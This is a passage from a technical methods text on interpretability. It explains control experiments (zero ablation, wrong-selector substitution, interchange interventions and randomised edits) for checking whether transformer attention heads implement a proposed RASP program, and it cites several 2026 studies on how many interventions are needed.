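| Why the head passes | Output set to zero | Wrong selector inserted |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses what it reads from the selected positions | Errors | Errors |
| It rests on a token with a value of zero | Little change | Errors |
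| It adds only a constant | Errors | Little change |
| The model ignores it | Little change | Little change |

Both controls are needed because deletion gives the same result for the first and third rows, and a wrong selector gives the same result for the first and second. If neither causes errors, another head may be doing the same job, so the next step is to repeat both controls on the whole group of heads.

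The wrong selector should predict clearly different positions. Hayes and colleagues set a limit of 0.4 on the IoU between the average patterns of their program categories, but all three models they checked exceeded it. Some of their wrong programs may therefore have resembled the right ones. Any such resemblance probably made the control milder than intended, so it doesn't explain why the wrong programs did so badly.

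Substituting a wrong selector rules out only crude alternatives, so the experiment also needs an alternative rule that agrees with the program on common inputs. On ten-letter strings, "9 minus the current index" gives the same position as the program's mirrored position, so substituting either selector gives the same result. An interchange intervention can distinguish the two rules by inserting the first-layer head's output from an eight-letter string at position 0 of a ten-letter one. The head being tested should then read from position 7 if it uses the mirrored position, or from position 9 if it follows the other rule.

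Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this idea into a procedure. They keep a list of candidate explanations, choose an intervention on which the candidates disagree, and discard those that predict the wrong result. They repeat this until the remaining candidates agree on the result of every allowed intervention. If the true explanation was on the list, those predictions are all correct.

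The procedure can fail if all the candidates share a mistake. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested networks that bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. Some of the resulting guarantees were wrong without any sign of a problem, and 20 additional random interventions exposed 69% of these wrong guarantees. Some edits should therefore be random, even if the program and its known rivals predict the same result for them.

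The remaining control is to repeat the substitutions and edits on longer or otherwise different inputs. For the reversal model, these are strings outside the training lengths, and for a bracket model, new structures and deeper nesting. If the original model fails on these inputs, the program should predict the same wrong answers. For a head in a language model, the new inputs are different kinds of text, since Hayes and colleagues measured perplexity on the same kind of stories they derived their programs from.

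If all the edits fail, the method may be at fault. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) includes a check that its interchange interventions can detect an effect where there should be one. For RASP, a suitable check is to make the same edits in a model that Tracr has compiled from the program, because its heads are known to move the right values. If the edits fail there too, their failure in a trained model isn't evidence that the model differs from the program.

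The number of edits also matters. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on the number of interventions needed to establish a claim about a network at a given error rate. Suppose the claim is that more than 90% of edits give the predicted output, with a 5% risk of accepting a false claim. If the true rate is 95%, the bound is about 180 edits on average. If it is 91%, the bound is about 5,200. In the paper's experiments on the components that carry an answer, the actual number of interventions was 3.5 to 19 times the bound.

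They also found that the result for one model may not hold for another. In five language models that differed only in their random seed, the number of heads needed to carry the answer in more than 95% of interventions was two in some and three in others. The edits therefore have to be repeated for each model that the program is supposed to describe.
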